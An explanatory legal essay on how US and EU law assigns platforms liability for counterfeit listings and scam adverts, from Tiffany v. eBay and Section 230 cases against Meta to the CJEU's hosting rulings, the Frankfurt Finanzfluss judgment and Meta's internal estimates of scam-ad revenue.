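The court did set one limit by treating willful blindness as knowledge. A company is willfully blind if it suspects wrongdoing and deliberately avoids investigating. eBay was far from willfully blind, because it had done far more than the flea markets in the earlier cases. But the court didn't say how much is enough, so a marketplace that spent a tenth as much as eBay couldn't tell from the ruling whether it had met the standard.

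It is also unclear what a platform "knows" when its software gives a listing a 60 per cent chance of being fake. Tiffany wanted eBay to presume that anyone offering five or more Tiffany items was selling counterfeits, but the courts found no factual basis for this. A score based on much better evidence would be harder to dismiss, so some companies may be reluctant to calculate one.

The judges thought market forces would solve most of this problem. Buyers who received fakes complained to eBay, including 125 about Tiffany items in the last six weeks of 2004. The risk of losing such customers gave eBay "a strong incentive" to remove counterfeits. In a footnote, the judges acknowledged the opposing argument that eBay also earns fees from undetected counterfeits.

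The trial record gives some support to the judges' view, since eBay had its fraud engine running by May 2002, before Tiffany's demand letters of 2003 and 2004. In 2003 or early 2004, eBay began warning people who tried to list Tiffany items. By late 2006, with the lawsuit under way, it was hiding new listings of certain brands from buyers for 6 to 12 hours so that the brands could check them first. Fear of losing in court may have contributed to these later measures. The record ends before eBay won, so it can't show whether eBay relaxed its policing after winning.

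### Cox v. Sony and the copyright rule

Copyright owners could once make a similar argument against companies that kept serving known infringers. Sony and other music companies sued Cox, a US internet provider, arguing that it kept repeat infringers to protect its subscription income while cutting off customers who didn't pay their bills. They relied on more than 163,000 notices linking Cox's subscribers to piracy, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). Cox had a policy against infringement and took steps such as sending warnings and suspending service, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

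The Supreme Court reversed the verdict on 25 March 2026. A provider is now liable for contributory infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement," according to the opinion, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. To prove intent, the copyright owner must show that the provider either actively induced the infringement or sold a service tailored to infringement. A file-sharing company that advertises free copies of new films, for example, would be inducing infringement. The tailored-service test is unlikely to apply to a general marketplace or an internet provider, because both have many lawful uses.

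All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but they split seven to two on the rule. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority, and Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed only with the result (Crouch, *Knowledge Isn't Enough*, 2026). According to a summary by AIPLA, an association of intellectual property lawyers, Sotomayor wanted to keep the older test, under which a company could be liable for contributing materially to infringement, and to leave room for other forms of secondary liability (*Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

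The music companies' theory relied on Cox's profit, but the majority's rule makes profit largely irrelevant to contributory liability. Profit still matters for vicarious liability, a separate doctrine that applies when a company has the right and ability to supervise the infringer and benefits financially from the infringement itself. The jury had also found Cox vicariously liable, but an appeals court threw out that finding in 2024 because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they pirated music. A marketplace that takes 15 per cent of every infringing sale would have a harder time using that defence. The Cox ruling also does not protect a company that infringes directly, for example by printing copied books itself.

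Whether the Cox rule extends to trademarks is unsettled. For example, a designer might report a scarf that carries a fake version of their label and a copied print, and the marketplace might leave it up. Under the Inwood test, the marketplace would be liable for the label because it continued to serve a seller it knew was infringing. It would apparently not be liable as a contributor for the print under Cox.

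A marketplace could argue that this difference makes no sense. Judges developed both doctrines from general tort law, and the Second Circuit used a copyright case to interpret the Inwood test. That case also described the trademark rule as the narrower of the two, but after Cox it is the broader. The designer can reply that the Supreme Court wrote the "continues to supply" rule in 1982, and lower courts must follow it until the justices replace it. The designer's argument seems stronger for now. If the justices did extend Cox to trademarks, a marketplace could agree with a brand's complaint and still leave the counterfeit on sale, risking only its reputation and other forms of liability.

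### Section 230 and scam adverts

Tiffany could sue eBay because Section 230 does not limit intellectual property law, but that exemption does not cover a buyer suing over an ordinary scam. Scams that started on social media cost Americans a reported $2.1 billion in 2025, according to FTC figures in American Banker's *Scam ads used a BofA exec. Now Meta faces the fallout*. Reported losses were largest on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, all owned by Meta.

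Congress passed Section 230 so that online services could moderate content without becoming liable for everything they missed. In 1995 a New York court had held the online service Prodigy responsible as the publisher of a libellous message because it had removed some other offensive messages. A service that removed nothing would have been less exposed to liability. Section 230 forbids courts to treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. But courts have generally read the protection to cover services that know about unlawful material and leave it up, so it equally protects companies that do no checking.

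*Calise v. Meta* tests how far this goes. Anastasia Groschen bought a toy through a Facebook advert and received something that looked completely different. Christopher Calise paid for a car engine kit that never came. They alleged that Meta courted advertisers in China while knowing that nearly 30 per cent of their adverts broke its rules, and that it told employees to ignore violations. Courts assume such allegations are true when deciding whether a case can go ahead, but they carry less weight than Sullivan's findings about eBay, which followed a week-long trial.

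In *Calise v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered separately for each claim where the alleged duty came from and what it would require Meta to do. Section 230 barred the negligence claim because it would have required Meta to vet adverts, which is a publisher's job. It also barred the unjust enrichment claim, which sought Meta's profits from the scams, because Meta could avoid making those profits only by vetting the adverts. The court suggested that a claim that Meta had failed to warn users might do better.

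The contract claims survived because Meta had promised in its terms to take "appropriate action" against harmful conduct, and a company can be liable for breaking a promise even if keeping it involves moderating adverts. The trial court then had to decide whether the promise was binding. In September 2025 it ruled that the plaintiffs had a plausible case, and it refused to apply a clause that limited what Meta would have to pay.

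Goldman objects in *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions* that the terms might only list what Meta is entitled to do to misbehaving users. He also asks who decides what is "appropriate." Meta banned the advertiser that cheated Calise, but the advertiser came back under another name. Richard Seeborg, another judge in the same district, has since read Meta's terms much as Goldman does, calling their language about preventing fraud "aspirational."

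In January 2026, the trial court allowed Meta to seek an early appeal. The appeal was before the Ninth Circuit by 5 August, the date of the National Consumer Law Center's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026). Even if the plaintiffs win, contract law may not give platforms much reason to police fraud. Meta could rewrite its terms to promise less, and it would lose few users because hardly anyone reads them.

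Judge Ryan Nelson, who wrote the 2024 opinion, also wrote a separate one criticising the precedents it applied. Before the internet, a bookshop or newsagent was liable for unlawful material only if it knew or had reason to know about it. Nelson thought Congress had meant to give online services only that protection. Courts had justified the broader immunity by arguing that it encourages companies to regulate themselves. He replied that when a company has "an economic incentive to permit unlawful content," immunity encourages willful blindness. His proposal would bring the law on scam adverts closer to the rule in the eBay case but, like that rule, would give platforms a reason to avoid learning too much.

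### When the platform's software helps write the advert

Section 230 covers only information that someone else provided. A platform loses the protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Meta now offers advertisers AI tools that generate text and images, so plaintiffs have begun to argue that Meta is a co-author of the fraudulent ads.

Seeborg decided two such cases on 24 March 2026, both about adverts that lured people into buying Chinese penny stocks whose promoters then sold their own shares. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts. Seeborg dismissed the case because the scammers alone had written the lies, and Meta's delivery tools treated honest and dishonest adverts alike. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that turns an advertiser's message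 into many versions with new text and images. Seeborg reasoned that Section 230 did not protect Meta if its software had generated some of the false statements. He let claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud proceed (Tushnet, 2026, *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*).

Seeborg was also unpersuaded by Meta's argument that it didn't know about the fraud because software had reviewed the adverts. Meta had chosen to use the software, he wrote, and could not now "claim it had no idea what was going on." Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, complains that this skips over the difficult question of when a machine "knows" something. He has a point, since a company whose software misses a scam is in a different position from one that ignores its software's warning. But if automated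 review could never give a company knowledge, a company could strengthen its legal defence by replacing its human reviewers with software.

The Bouck plaintiffs' success lasted less than three months. Federal law bars most class actions brought under state law over false statements about nationally traded shares. Meta argued that if it had helped write the adverts, the case was about its own false statements and therefore belonged under securities law. Seeborg agreed and dismissed the case on 11 June. In July, another judge dismissed two similar cases, *Daigneau* and *Irving*, on the same ground.

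That obstacle applies only to shares. A buyer who paid $60 for pills that never arrived could still use Seeborg's reasoning about AI-written adverts, although other judges don't have to follow it. His two March rulings give platforms slightly odd incentives, because a platform is protected when it finds the people most likely to fall for a scam but may not be when it writes the scam's slogan. A cautious platform could respond by screening what its writing tools produce, or by withholding those tools from new advertisers, without changing how it delivers adverts.

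*Forrest v. Meta* is the case to watch. Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued over adverts that used his likeness to promote bogus investments. *Meta must face Australian billionaire Forrest's US lawsuit* (Stempel, June 2024) reported that Judge Casey Pitts had refused to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* treats that ruling as a forerunner of *Bouck*, since Forrest also argues that Meta's tools shaped the adverts. He is suing for himself, not for a class of shareholders, so the law that ended *Bouck* is less of a threat to him.

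To prove his theory, Forrest would need Meta's records of how each advert finally appeared to users. Meta did not keep them, even though Forrest's lawyers had put the company on notice in 2019. On 10 August 2026, according to The Star's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026), Pitts ruled against Meta for losing the evidence. AFP reported that he called Meta's claim that it had needed two years to discover the data existed "simply not credible." He found gross negligence but no intent to harm Forrest's case.

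Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over 'gross negligence' in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026) describes two sanctions that Pitts imposed. The first bars Meta from arguing that Forrest needed its data to prove his claims. Under the second, if the case reaches a jury, the judge will instruct jurors to treat each missing record as an instance in which Meta's tools helped create a scam advert. Pitts also ordered Meta to pay Forrest's fees and costs. Without such sanctions, a platform facing claims like these would be better off losing its records than keeping them. AFP reported that Pitts was expected to hear Meta's immunity argument by the end of 2026, so Forrest could still lose before trial.

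Section 230's effect on a claim like Forrest's over his likeness depends on which federal appeals court's law applies. The Ninth Circuit has held that the statute's exemption for intellectual property covers only federal rights. The right to control commercial use of one's face comes from state law, so Section 230 can still protect platforms from such claims in California. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia disagreed in 2021, in a case the newsreader Karen Hepp brought over the use of her photograph in adverts on Facebook. A celebrity in a deepfake advert may have a better case in Pennsylvania than in California.

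### Regulators and state governments

In September 2026 the FTC issued a notice about platforms that optimize impersonators' ads, the part of the business that Seeborg held to be immune. The agency's existing rule, in force since 2024, prohibits impersonating companies and government bodies. The notice was only a request for comment, and the agency would have to complete further stages before any new duty took effect.

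A rule like this would probably face a challenge under Section 230, which has an exception for federal criminal prosecutions but not for the FTC's civil cases. Meta could cite Suddeth and argue that optimization is neutral. The FTC won a somewhat similar case in 2016, though, when the Second Circuit ruled against LeadClick, an advertising network whose partners promoted diet products through fake news sites. LeadClick knew about the deception and had the power to control it, and the court held that Section 230 did not protect it because it had taken part in the scheme itself. But LeadClick dealt directly with a limited number of partners, and it would be harder to prove that Meta knew about one deceptive advert among the millions in its automated auctions.

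States and consumer groups are also suing. Rhode Island alleged in October 2026 that Meta profited from scam adverts and helped to create them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads*). The allegation that Meta helped to create the adverts matters more legally, because profit alone does not remove Section 230 immunity. The Consumer Federation of America is suing Meta in Washington, DC, for misleading consumers about its platform's safety. Ben Winters, writing for the federation, reports that Meta relies on Section 230 and on its terms of service, which it says prevent the group from suing there. In Calise, Meta argued that those terms bind its users and not Meta.

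### Removal on request

Some US laws give victims a way to get material removed without having to win a lawsuit. The oldest is section 512 of the copyright statute, which Congress passed in 1998. It protects a host from paying damages for its users' infringement if the host has a policy of terminating repeat infringers, registers an agent to receive complaints and follows a set procedure:

1. The copyright owner sends the agent a signed notice identifying the work and the infringing copy, and stating a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
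2. The host removes the copy "expeditiously" and tells the user who posted it.
3. The user can send a counter-notice, swearing under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake.
4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the copyright owner and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner goes to court first.

The host doesn't have to search for infringement to keep this protection. But it can lose the protection if it ignores obvious signs of infringement, or if it profits directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can be liable for the resulting harm, which gives honest sellers some defence against malicious complaints.

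Under Section 512, hosts remove material quickly and copyright owners give up the chance of damages from them. Cox makes this bargain less valuable to hosts, because if ignoring a notice no longer makes a host liable as a contributor, the protection mainly helps against direct and vicarious claims. Large platforms already have takedown systems and will probably keep them, but a new company has less reason to build one.

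The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, directly requires platforms that host users' content to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, these platforms have had to provide a way to report such images. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The FTC can take action against platforms that don't comply. The Act has no counter-notice procedure and protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so a platform in doubt has good reason to delete. That may be sensible for intimate images, where removing an image wrongly usually does much less damage than wrongly leaving it up. Applied to shop listings, the same rules would let a competitor shut down an honest seller's business by filing false reports.

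Neither law helps Mark Cuban much, whose face appears in the diabetes adverts. He probably doesn't own the copyright in the footage the scammers altered, and the adverts are not intimate images. The NO FAKES Act, a bill reintroduced in both houses of Congress in April 2025, would give everyone a federal right over realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised copies after a notice and, in many cases, use digital fingerprints to catch reposts of the same file. A new AI-made version could still escape detection. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

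The AI-written handbook by an invented dietitian falls outside all of these laws. If the text copies a real author's book, that author can send a section 512 notice. Otherwise, nobody has a copyright to assert, and because the dietitian is invented, her photograph doesn't give anyone a likeness claim. The book doesn't infringe a trademark if the publisher avoids using someone else's. The INFORM Consumers Act requires marketplaces to verify their larger sellers, which may help establish who is behind a listing but not whether an author is real. The FTC could pursue the publisher for deceiving customers, if it could find the publisher and considered a $15 paperback worth pursuing. A reader who wanted compensation from the marketplace would first have to overcome Section 230, most likely by showing that the marketplace had broken a promise in its terms of service.

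## European law: when a platform loses its protection as a host

European law protects platforms less generously than Section 230, because the protection depends on what the platform knew and how it responded. The hosting exemption is in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. It covers information that a company stores at a user's request, provided the company meets one of two conditions:

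- It does not know about the illegal activity or content. To avoid paying damages, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent.
- Once it knows or becomes aware, it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it.

A platform that ignores a precise report of a fake listing can therefore lose the exemption. Since *Cox*, by contrast, a copyright owner in the United States has had to prove that the provider intended the infringement.

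A person suing a platform that has lost the exemption must still show that the platform is liable under some other law, such as trademark or data protection law. A platform that keeps the exemption can still face a court order to stop or prevent an infringement.

The exemption does not apply when the user acts under the platform's authority or control. A marketplace also cannot use it as a defence against consumer protection claims if a listing would lead an average shopper to believe that the marketplace itself was supplying the product.

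A company must also qualify as a host. According to *Meta, Scam Ads and the Shrinking Scope of the Hosting Exemption* (Baneke, Wolters and Ciusca, 2026), three judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union between December 2025 and July 2026 made that much harder for platforms that rank content. The Court interprets EU law, and national courts apply its answers to the facts.

### Neutral and active hosts

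In 2010, in a case about Google's sale of brand names as advertising keywords, the Court held that a host must play a neutral role. It relied on a recital, or introductory passage, in the E-Commerce Directive, the 2000 law that contained the exemption before the DSA. The recital refers to activity of a "mere technical, automatic and passive nature", meaning that the company neither knows nor controls the information. The recital was an odd basis for a rule about hosts, because it describes running a communication network and storing information temporarily. Advocate General Niilo Jääskinen, who advised the Court in its next major case, thought the recital did not concern hosting.

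In that case, *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company had sued eBay in London over listings for counterfeits, testers never meant for sale and products intended for markets outside Europe. The Court held that a marketplace does not lose the exemption merely by storing sellers' offers, setting its terms and charging for the service. But it loses the exemption for offers it has helped to promote or present more attractively, because that help gives it knowledge of the offers or control over them.

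Even a neutral marketplace loses the exemption if it is aware of facts from which a "diligent economic operator" should have recognised that an offer was illegal. This test is more demanding than the American rule in *Tiffany*, because a marketplace may have to draw conclusions from suspicious circumstances. A vague complaint from a brand may not be enough, but national courts must take it into account.

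In *Louboutin v. Amazon* (2022), the shoemaker got around the exemption by arguing that Amazon had infringed its trademark directly. Other companies were selling red-soled high heels on Amazon. Amazon displayed their adverts alongside its own, under its logo, and offered to store and ship their goods. The Court held that Amazon might itself be using the trademark if reasonably observant shoppers got the impression that Amazon was the seller. The reasoning depended on how the listings looked to shoppers, not on how Amazon ranked them. Amazon could reduce the risk by labelling other companies' listings more clearly, without checking whether those companies were honest.

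### When ranking becomes control

For years, platforms had good reason to think they could rank content automatically and keep the exemption. The digital rights group EFF points out that in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the Court treated a video site as generally able to use the exemption even though it categorises, ranks and recommends videos.

In *Russmedia*, the first of the three recent judgments, the court used data protection law to bypass the exemption. In 2018 an unknown person placed an advert on a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia. The advert included a woman's photographs and phone number and falsely said she offered sexual services. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it.

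On 2 December 2025 the Court held that Russmedia shared responsibility with the advertiser for the use of her personal data. Russmedia published adverts for its own commercial purposes, helped determine how they appeared, and reserved the right to copy and distribute them. A platform can therefore be responsible under data protection law without knowing what an advert contains, as the German law firm Loschelder (2026) explains.

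The judgment requires marketplaces to look for sensitive data, such as details of someone's health or sex life, in adverts before publishing them. They must then check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. A diabetes advert that falsely presented Mark Cuban as a patient might require this check, since the Court treated the false claim about the woman as sensitive data. An advert in which a fake Mark Cuban recommended shares probably would not, because a name and face are not usually sensitive data in themselves.

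The judgment of 16 June 2026 joined two French disputes that had nothing to do with fraud. WebGroup and another Czech company were challenging age checks on their pornographic websites. Coyote System, which runs a navigation service, was challenging a rule that let the authorities temporarily stop it from passing on drivers' warnings about certain roadside checks. Only Coyote's case raised the question of hosting. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026) sets out the reasoning:

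1. A host must have neither knowledge of the information it stores nor control over it.
2. These are separate requirements, so a company with control loses the exemption even if automation means that it never becomes aware of the information.
3. A company has control if its algorithm goes beyond categorising and indexing, and determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" information reaches people.
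4. It makes no difference that the company does nothing further to promote, change or delete particular items.

The algorithm must also serve the interests of the company or its service. The Court left it to the French court to decide whether Coyote's algorithm met this test, according to De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)*. Coyote's software combines drivers' reports, filters out unconfirmed ones and generates traffic information. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar thought that this produced something new. That would have been a narrower reason for denying Coyote the exemption, and it might not apply to a site that only ranks its users' posts. The Court's broader wording seems to describe Facebook's feed at least as well as a navigation service.

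Lawyers disagree about how much of the exemption is left. Linklaters' *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* warns that the ruling could lead to a surge of claims over users' content. But Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026) notes that a platform does not lose its protection by using technology that merely organises information. The exemption probably still covers a site that lists second-hand bicycles by town, but not a feed that selects posts to keep people watching.

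*AGCOM v. Google Ireland*, decided on 16 July 2026, concerned a platform's knowledge of the content it hosts. Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, had fined Google €750,000 over YouTube videos that promoted online gambling and ordered it to remove 630 videos, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Multimedia platforms* (2026). The videos' creator belonged to YouTube's partner programme, through which Google shares advertising revenue with channels that meet its conditions. Before accepting a channel, Google examines its main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and details such as titles and descriptions.

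The Court held that this examination, whether done by staff or software, gives Google specific knowledge of a channel's essential content. Google therefore could not use the exemption for these videos, subject to the Italian court's check of the facts. According to the full judgment, in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), Google's review also covers originality and quality. YouTube may now have difficulty claiming ignorance if it accepts a channel that consists mainly of AI-made celebrity endorsements.

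Google's share of the revenue was not enough to remove the exemption. Its examination of the videos mattered more, so a platform that paid creators without looking at their videos might be better protected. The Court limited this incentive not to look by holding that ordinary screening for illegal content, a chance discovery or an outsider's tip does not make a host active. Article 7 of the DSA now makes clear that hosts do not lose the exemption solely because they investigate voluntarily and in good faith.

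### The Finanzfluss judgment

Finanzfluss is a German financial education company with 1.65 million YouTube subscribers. From 2024, adverts and profiles on Facebook and Instagram used its name, its logo or the face of its co-founder, Thomas Kehl, to offer investment tips. People who responded ended up in WhatsApp groups that promoted fraudulent investments.

In the interview *Es ist nicht mehr diese plumpe Masche von früher* (Scheibchen, 2026), Kehl said that AI-generated videos and forged chats had made the scam look very professional. One man who had lost about €50,000 wrote to Kehl and blamed Kehl's share tips. Finanzfluss does not give share tips, and the man's screenshots showed WhatsApp conversations with an impostor.

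The fraudsters built up accounts over several weeks and then launched large numbers of adverts in a single day. Finanzfluss reported more than 250 infringements in one month through Meta's tool for brand owners, and more than a thousand adverts from over 300 accounts in all, which required a full-time employee. Meta eventually removed what Finanzfluss reported, but sometimes took up to two months, and new fakes appeared almost daily.

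Finanzfluss and Kehl sued in the summer of 2025. Meta replied that it was a neutral host that supplied infrastructure and automated tools while users chose the content, targeting and placement. On that view, it had to act only when someone told it about a particular fake.

The Frankfurt Regional Court rejected this defence on 16 September 2026. According to *Meta faces up to 250,000 euro fine per fake Finanzfluss ad* (Rijo, 2026), the court held that Meta's advertising auction and feed algorithms gave it control over what users saw. Meta was therefore not a host under Article 6 and could not defend itself by saying it did not know about each new advert. The auction closely fits the *Coyote* test because it decides which advert each person sees to earn Meta money. Six months earlier in California, Judge Seeborg had treated Meta's delivery tools as neutral in *Suddeth*.

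The German judges might have reached a similar result on narrower grounds. Finanzfluss had sent Meta hundreds of reports and a letter explaining how to recognise the fakes, so the judges could have asked whether Meta knew enough to act but did so too slowly. Such a ruling would have let platforms that rank content keep the exemption, but it would have given Finanzfluss less protection against fakes it had not yet found.

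The court ordered Meta to:

- stop distributing outsiders' content that uses the Finanzfluss name or Kehl's name or image without consent, in the forms shown in the court file or essentially identical ones;
- list the infringing items, with the number of views and Meta's revenue from each;
- compensate both claimants for their losses, and Kehl for non-financial harm as well;
- pay €3,568.81 towards their legal costs from before the lawsuit.

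Each breach of the first order could bring a fine of up to €250,000, more than the advertising income from ten thousand sales of the fake pills in the earlier example. If 250 new fakes appeared in a month, the theoretical maximum would be €62.5 million. But a German court would first have to find Meta at fault, and it could set much smaller fines.

The order to disclose revenue may also matter because German law lets trademark owners base their damages on the infringer's profit. Meta could argue that its revenue from the fakes overstates its profit, as in the earlier auction example.

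The judgment does not make Meta liable for everything on its sites. The court dismissed the copyright claim and narrowed injunction requests that it found too vague. The orders protect only Finanzfluss and Kehl, so fraudsters can switch to impersonating someone else. Kehl said scammers had already exploited the reputation of the doctor Eckart von Hirschhausen.

The judgment was not final when the court issued it, and Meta was considering legal action, according to ZDFheute's *Meta haftet für Fake-Werbung auf Instagram und Facebook* (2026). In Germany, a losing party has a month from receiving the full judgment to appeal. It is unclear whether Meta appealed.

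### Does liability for ranking misplace the blame?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, objects that the ruling shifts blame from fraudsters to platforms. Its paper *European Courts Set a Dangerous Precedent for Platform Liability* (Johnson, 2026) argues that punishing Meta will not deter the fraudsters and will discourage platforms from using algorithms, so users would see random adverts and small businesses would lose a cheap way to reach likely customers. Johnson also thinks it is unrealistic to treat automatic ranking as evidence that a platform knows what it is ranking.

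This last argument rests on a misreading of the *Coyote* test. Control removes the exemption even when the platform knows nothing of the fraud, so a court doesn't have to infer knowledge from ranking. But this correction does little to help a platform in practice, because the platform can now be liable for fraud that it had no realistic chance of noticing.

Kehl said that many of the advertisers appeared to be shell companies in Asia, and that outsiders could hardly trace the people behind them. But Meta was taking these companies' money and could refuse their adverts. The fakes were also unusually easy to recognise, because Finanzfluss never advertises. Blocking adverts in its name would have carried little risk of removing legitimate ones.

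Meta is also unlikely to abandon ranking, which is central to how it earns money. Stricter screening would probably cost it less than showing adverts at random. Small businesses might still suffer from delays, identity checks and wrongly rejected adverts.

EFF makes a stronger objection, that the *Coyote* test is hard to reconcile with the Court's earlier treatment of YouTube. When negotiating the DSA, lawmakers also rejected proposals to deny the exemption to platforms that organise or promote content. The Act regulates recommendation algorithms but leaves the exemption in place. It also defines an online platform as a type of hosting service, so if ranking stopped Facebook from being a host, Meta could argue that many of the Act's duties no longer applied to it.

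Free expression is also at risk. EU law bars governments from making hosts monitor everything their users post, but a platform that loses its status as a host loses that protection too, as Simkins notes. EFF fears that platforms would respond by removing lawful posts.

These concerns are much more serious for users' posts than for paid adverts. Meta charges for adverts and already screens them, and an advertiser whose advert is wrongly rejected usually loses some business but isn't silenced. A rule limited to paid adverts would have dealt with many of the Finanzfluss fakes, but not the fake profiles. The Frankfurt court's reasoning covers both the ad auction and the feed, so a higher court could limit it to the auction without restoring Meta's protection for adverts.

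### How a bank could recover a refund from a platform

The Finanzfluss judgment does not refund the people who lost money. A planned EU law, the Payment Services Regulation, would make banks refund some fraud victims. Negotiators dropped most of the broader liability they had considered for technology companies, according to Freshfields' *PSD3/PSR* (2026). They kept a right of recourse, which would let banks recover the refunds from platforms. The European Parliament's *Payment services deal* says a platform will owe the bank if someone told it about the fraudulent content and it failed to remove it.

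Suppose a fraudster runs a Facebook advert with an AI-made video of a bank's chief executive, who tells customers to sign up for a security check. A €5,000 payment might then go through these steps:

1. On Monday, the bank reports the advert to Meta, which leaves it up.
2. On Thursday, a customer responds to the advert. The fraudster phones her, with the bank's number showing on her screen, and persuades her to transfer €5,000.
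3. When she realises what has happened, she promptly tells the bank and the police.
4. Within 15 business days, the bank refunds her or explains in writing why it won't. It can refuse only if it has objective reasons to suspect her of fraud or gross negligence.
5. The bank claims the €5,000 from Meta.

The phone call matters because the refund rule applies only when a fraudster pretends to be the victim's own bank and uses a channel that appears to belong to it, such as its phone number or email address. The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) notes that the rule does not cover payments to a fake investment adviser. The man who lost €50,000 to the false Kehl would get no refund under this rule, so his bank would have none to recover from Meta.

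| What happened | Who would probably bear the €5,000 loss |
|---|---|
| The bank reported the advert, and Meta left it up | Meta |
| The bank reported the advert, and Meta removed it promptly | The bank |
| Nobody reported the advert before the customer paid | The bank |
| The fraudster posed as an investment adviser | The customer |

In the threshold model, this would make the platform pay the buyer's whole loss for a reported advert and nothing for an unreported one. As under the *Tiffany* rule, platforms would have more reason to act on reports than to search. Banks would gain a reason to search, because each report could save them a later refund, and they are better equipped to search than most victims. But a bank might have to report each new AI-made version of the advert. It would also have to show that the reported advert led to the payment, which could be difficult if the platform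 kept poor records.

Another part of the regulation might do more for people like Kehl's followers. It would require anyone advertising financial services on a very large platform to show that they have permission to offer them in the country concerned, or that they don't need it. The shell companies behind the Finanzfluss adverts would have struggled to pass such a check if it were done honestly.

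The Council, which represents the EU's governments, adopted its position on 5 November 2026, and a parliamentary committee approved the text on 1 December. The full Parliament is due to vote on 14 December. Most of the rules will apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, so if that happens in January 2027, banks could start making these claims around October 2028.

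## Internal documents: how Meta weighed scam revenue against enforcement

Whether a fine or a right of recourse changes a platform's behaviour depends partly on how much the platform earns from fraud. Outsiders usually have to guess this amount, but some of Meta's own estimates are now public. In November and December 2025, Reuters described internal documents that Meta's finance, legal, lobbying, engineering and safety teams had written over the previous four years. The reporting won a Pulitzer Prize, and the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the stories.

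### The revenue estimates

Late in 2024, Meta projected that 10.1 per cent of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods, including illegal online casinos and prohibited medical products. The figures Reuters reported do not separate adverts made with AI from the rest. Meta also estimated that it earned about $7 billion a year from a narrower category, "higher risk" scam adverts that show clear signs of fraud, and that users saw these adverts 15 billion times a day.

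Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive." He said the company later found that the true figure was lower, but he would not reveal it. Rima Amin, a security policy manager at Meta, discussed the estimate at a London advertising conference in early 2026. According to Campaign Asia's *Adland faces calls to tackle scam ads*, she said it included adverts that were merely suspicious, and others from legitimate businesses that used tactics scammers copy, such as deep discounts. She thought high-risk scams "might" bring in 3 to 4 per cent of revenue, but said this was not a validated number.

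The Media Leader's *Meta admits revenue from fraud and scam ads* (2026) notes that this would be $5 billion to $7 billion for 2024. Amin's figure roughly matches the $7 billion in the leaked document, or 4.3 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The disagreement is over how much of the other $9 billion came from fraud, from other banned products and from honest advertisers.

The estimates may also have missed some fraud, because Meta's rules did not cover all of it. In April 2025 staff found that an account claiming to belong to Canada's prime minister had run $250,000 of cryptocurrency scam adverts. One document reads, "Current policies would not flag this account!" Stone said Meta removed the adverts for other reasons. When police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, its staff concluded that only 23 per cent broke the rules.

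As evidence of progress, Stone said user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58 per cent in 18 months and Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts so far in 2025. According to The Record's *Meta says it culled millions of scam ads*, the total for the year reached 159 million, and Meta removed 92 per cent of those adverts before anyone reported them. These totals can't be compared with the 15 billion daily views, because a single advert may appear millions of times.

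The fall in user reports is more informative, but people have to recognise a scam and bother to report it. More convincing AI fakes could reduce reports without reducing fraud. Users may also have given up on reporting, since Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96 per cent of valid reports about scam messages.

### The threshold for a ban

In 2022 Meta classed scam adverts as a "low severity" problem and told staff to concentrate on fraudsters posing as celebrities or major brands. According to one document, impersonation risked upsetting advertisers and public figures, which could reduce engagement and revenue. This fits the research on counterfeits, in which large brands have the most leverage over a platform.

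By 2024, Meta's software was estimating the probability that each advertiser was committing fraud. Meta banned an advertiser only if the probability was at least 95 per cent. If the estimates are accurate, advertisers at that threshold include 19 fraudsters for every honest business. Advertisers at 90 per cent include nine fraudsters for every honest business, and Meta would let all of them keep advertising.

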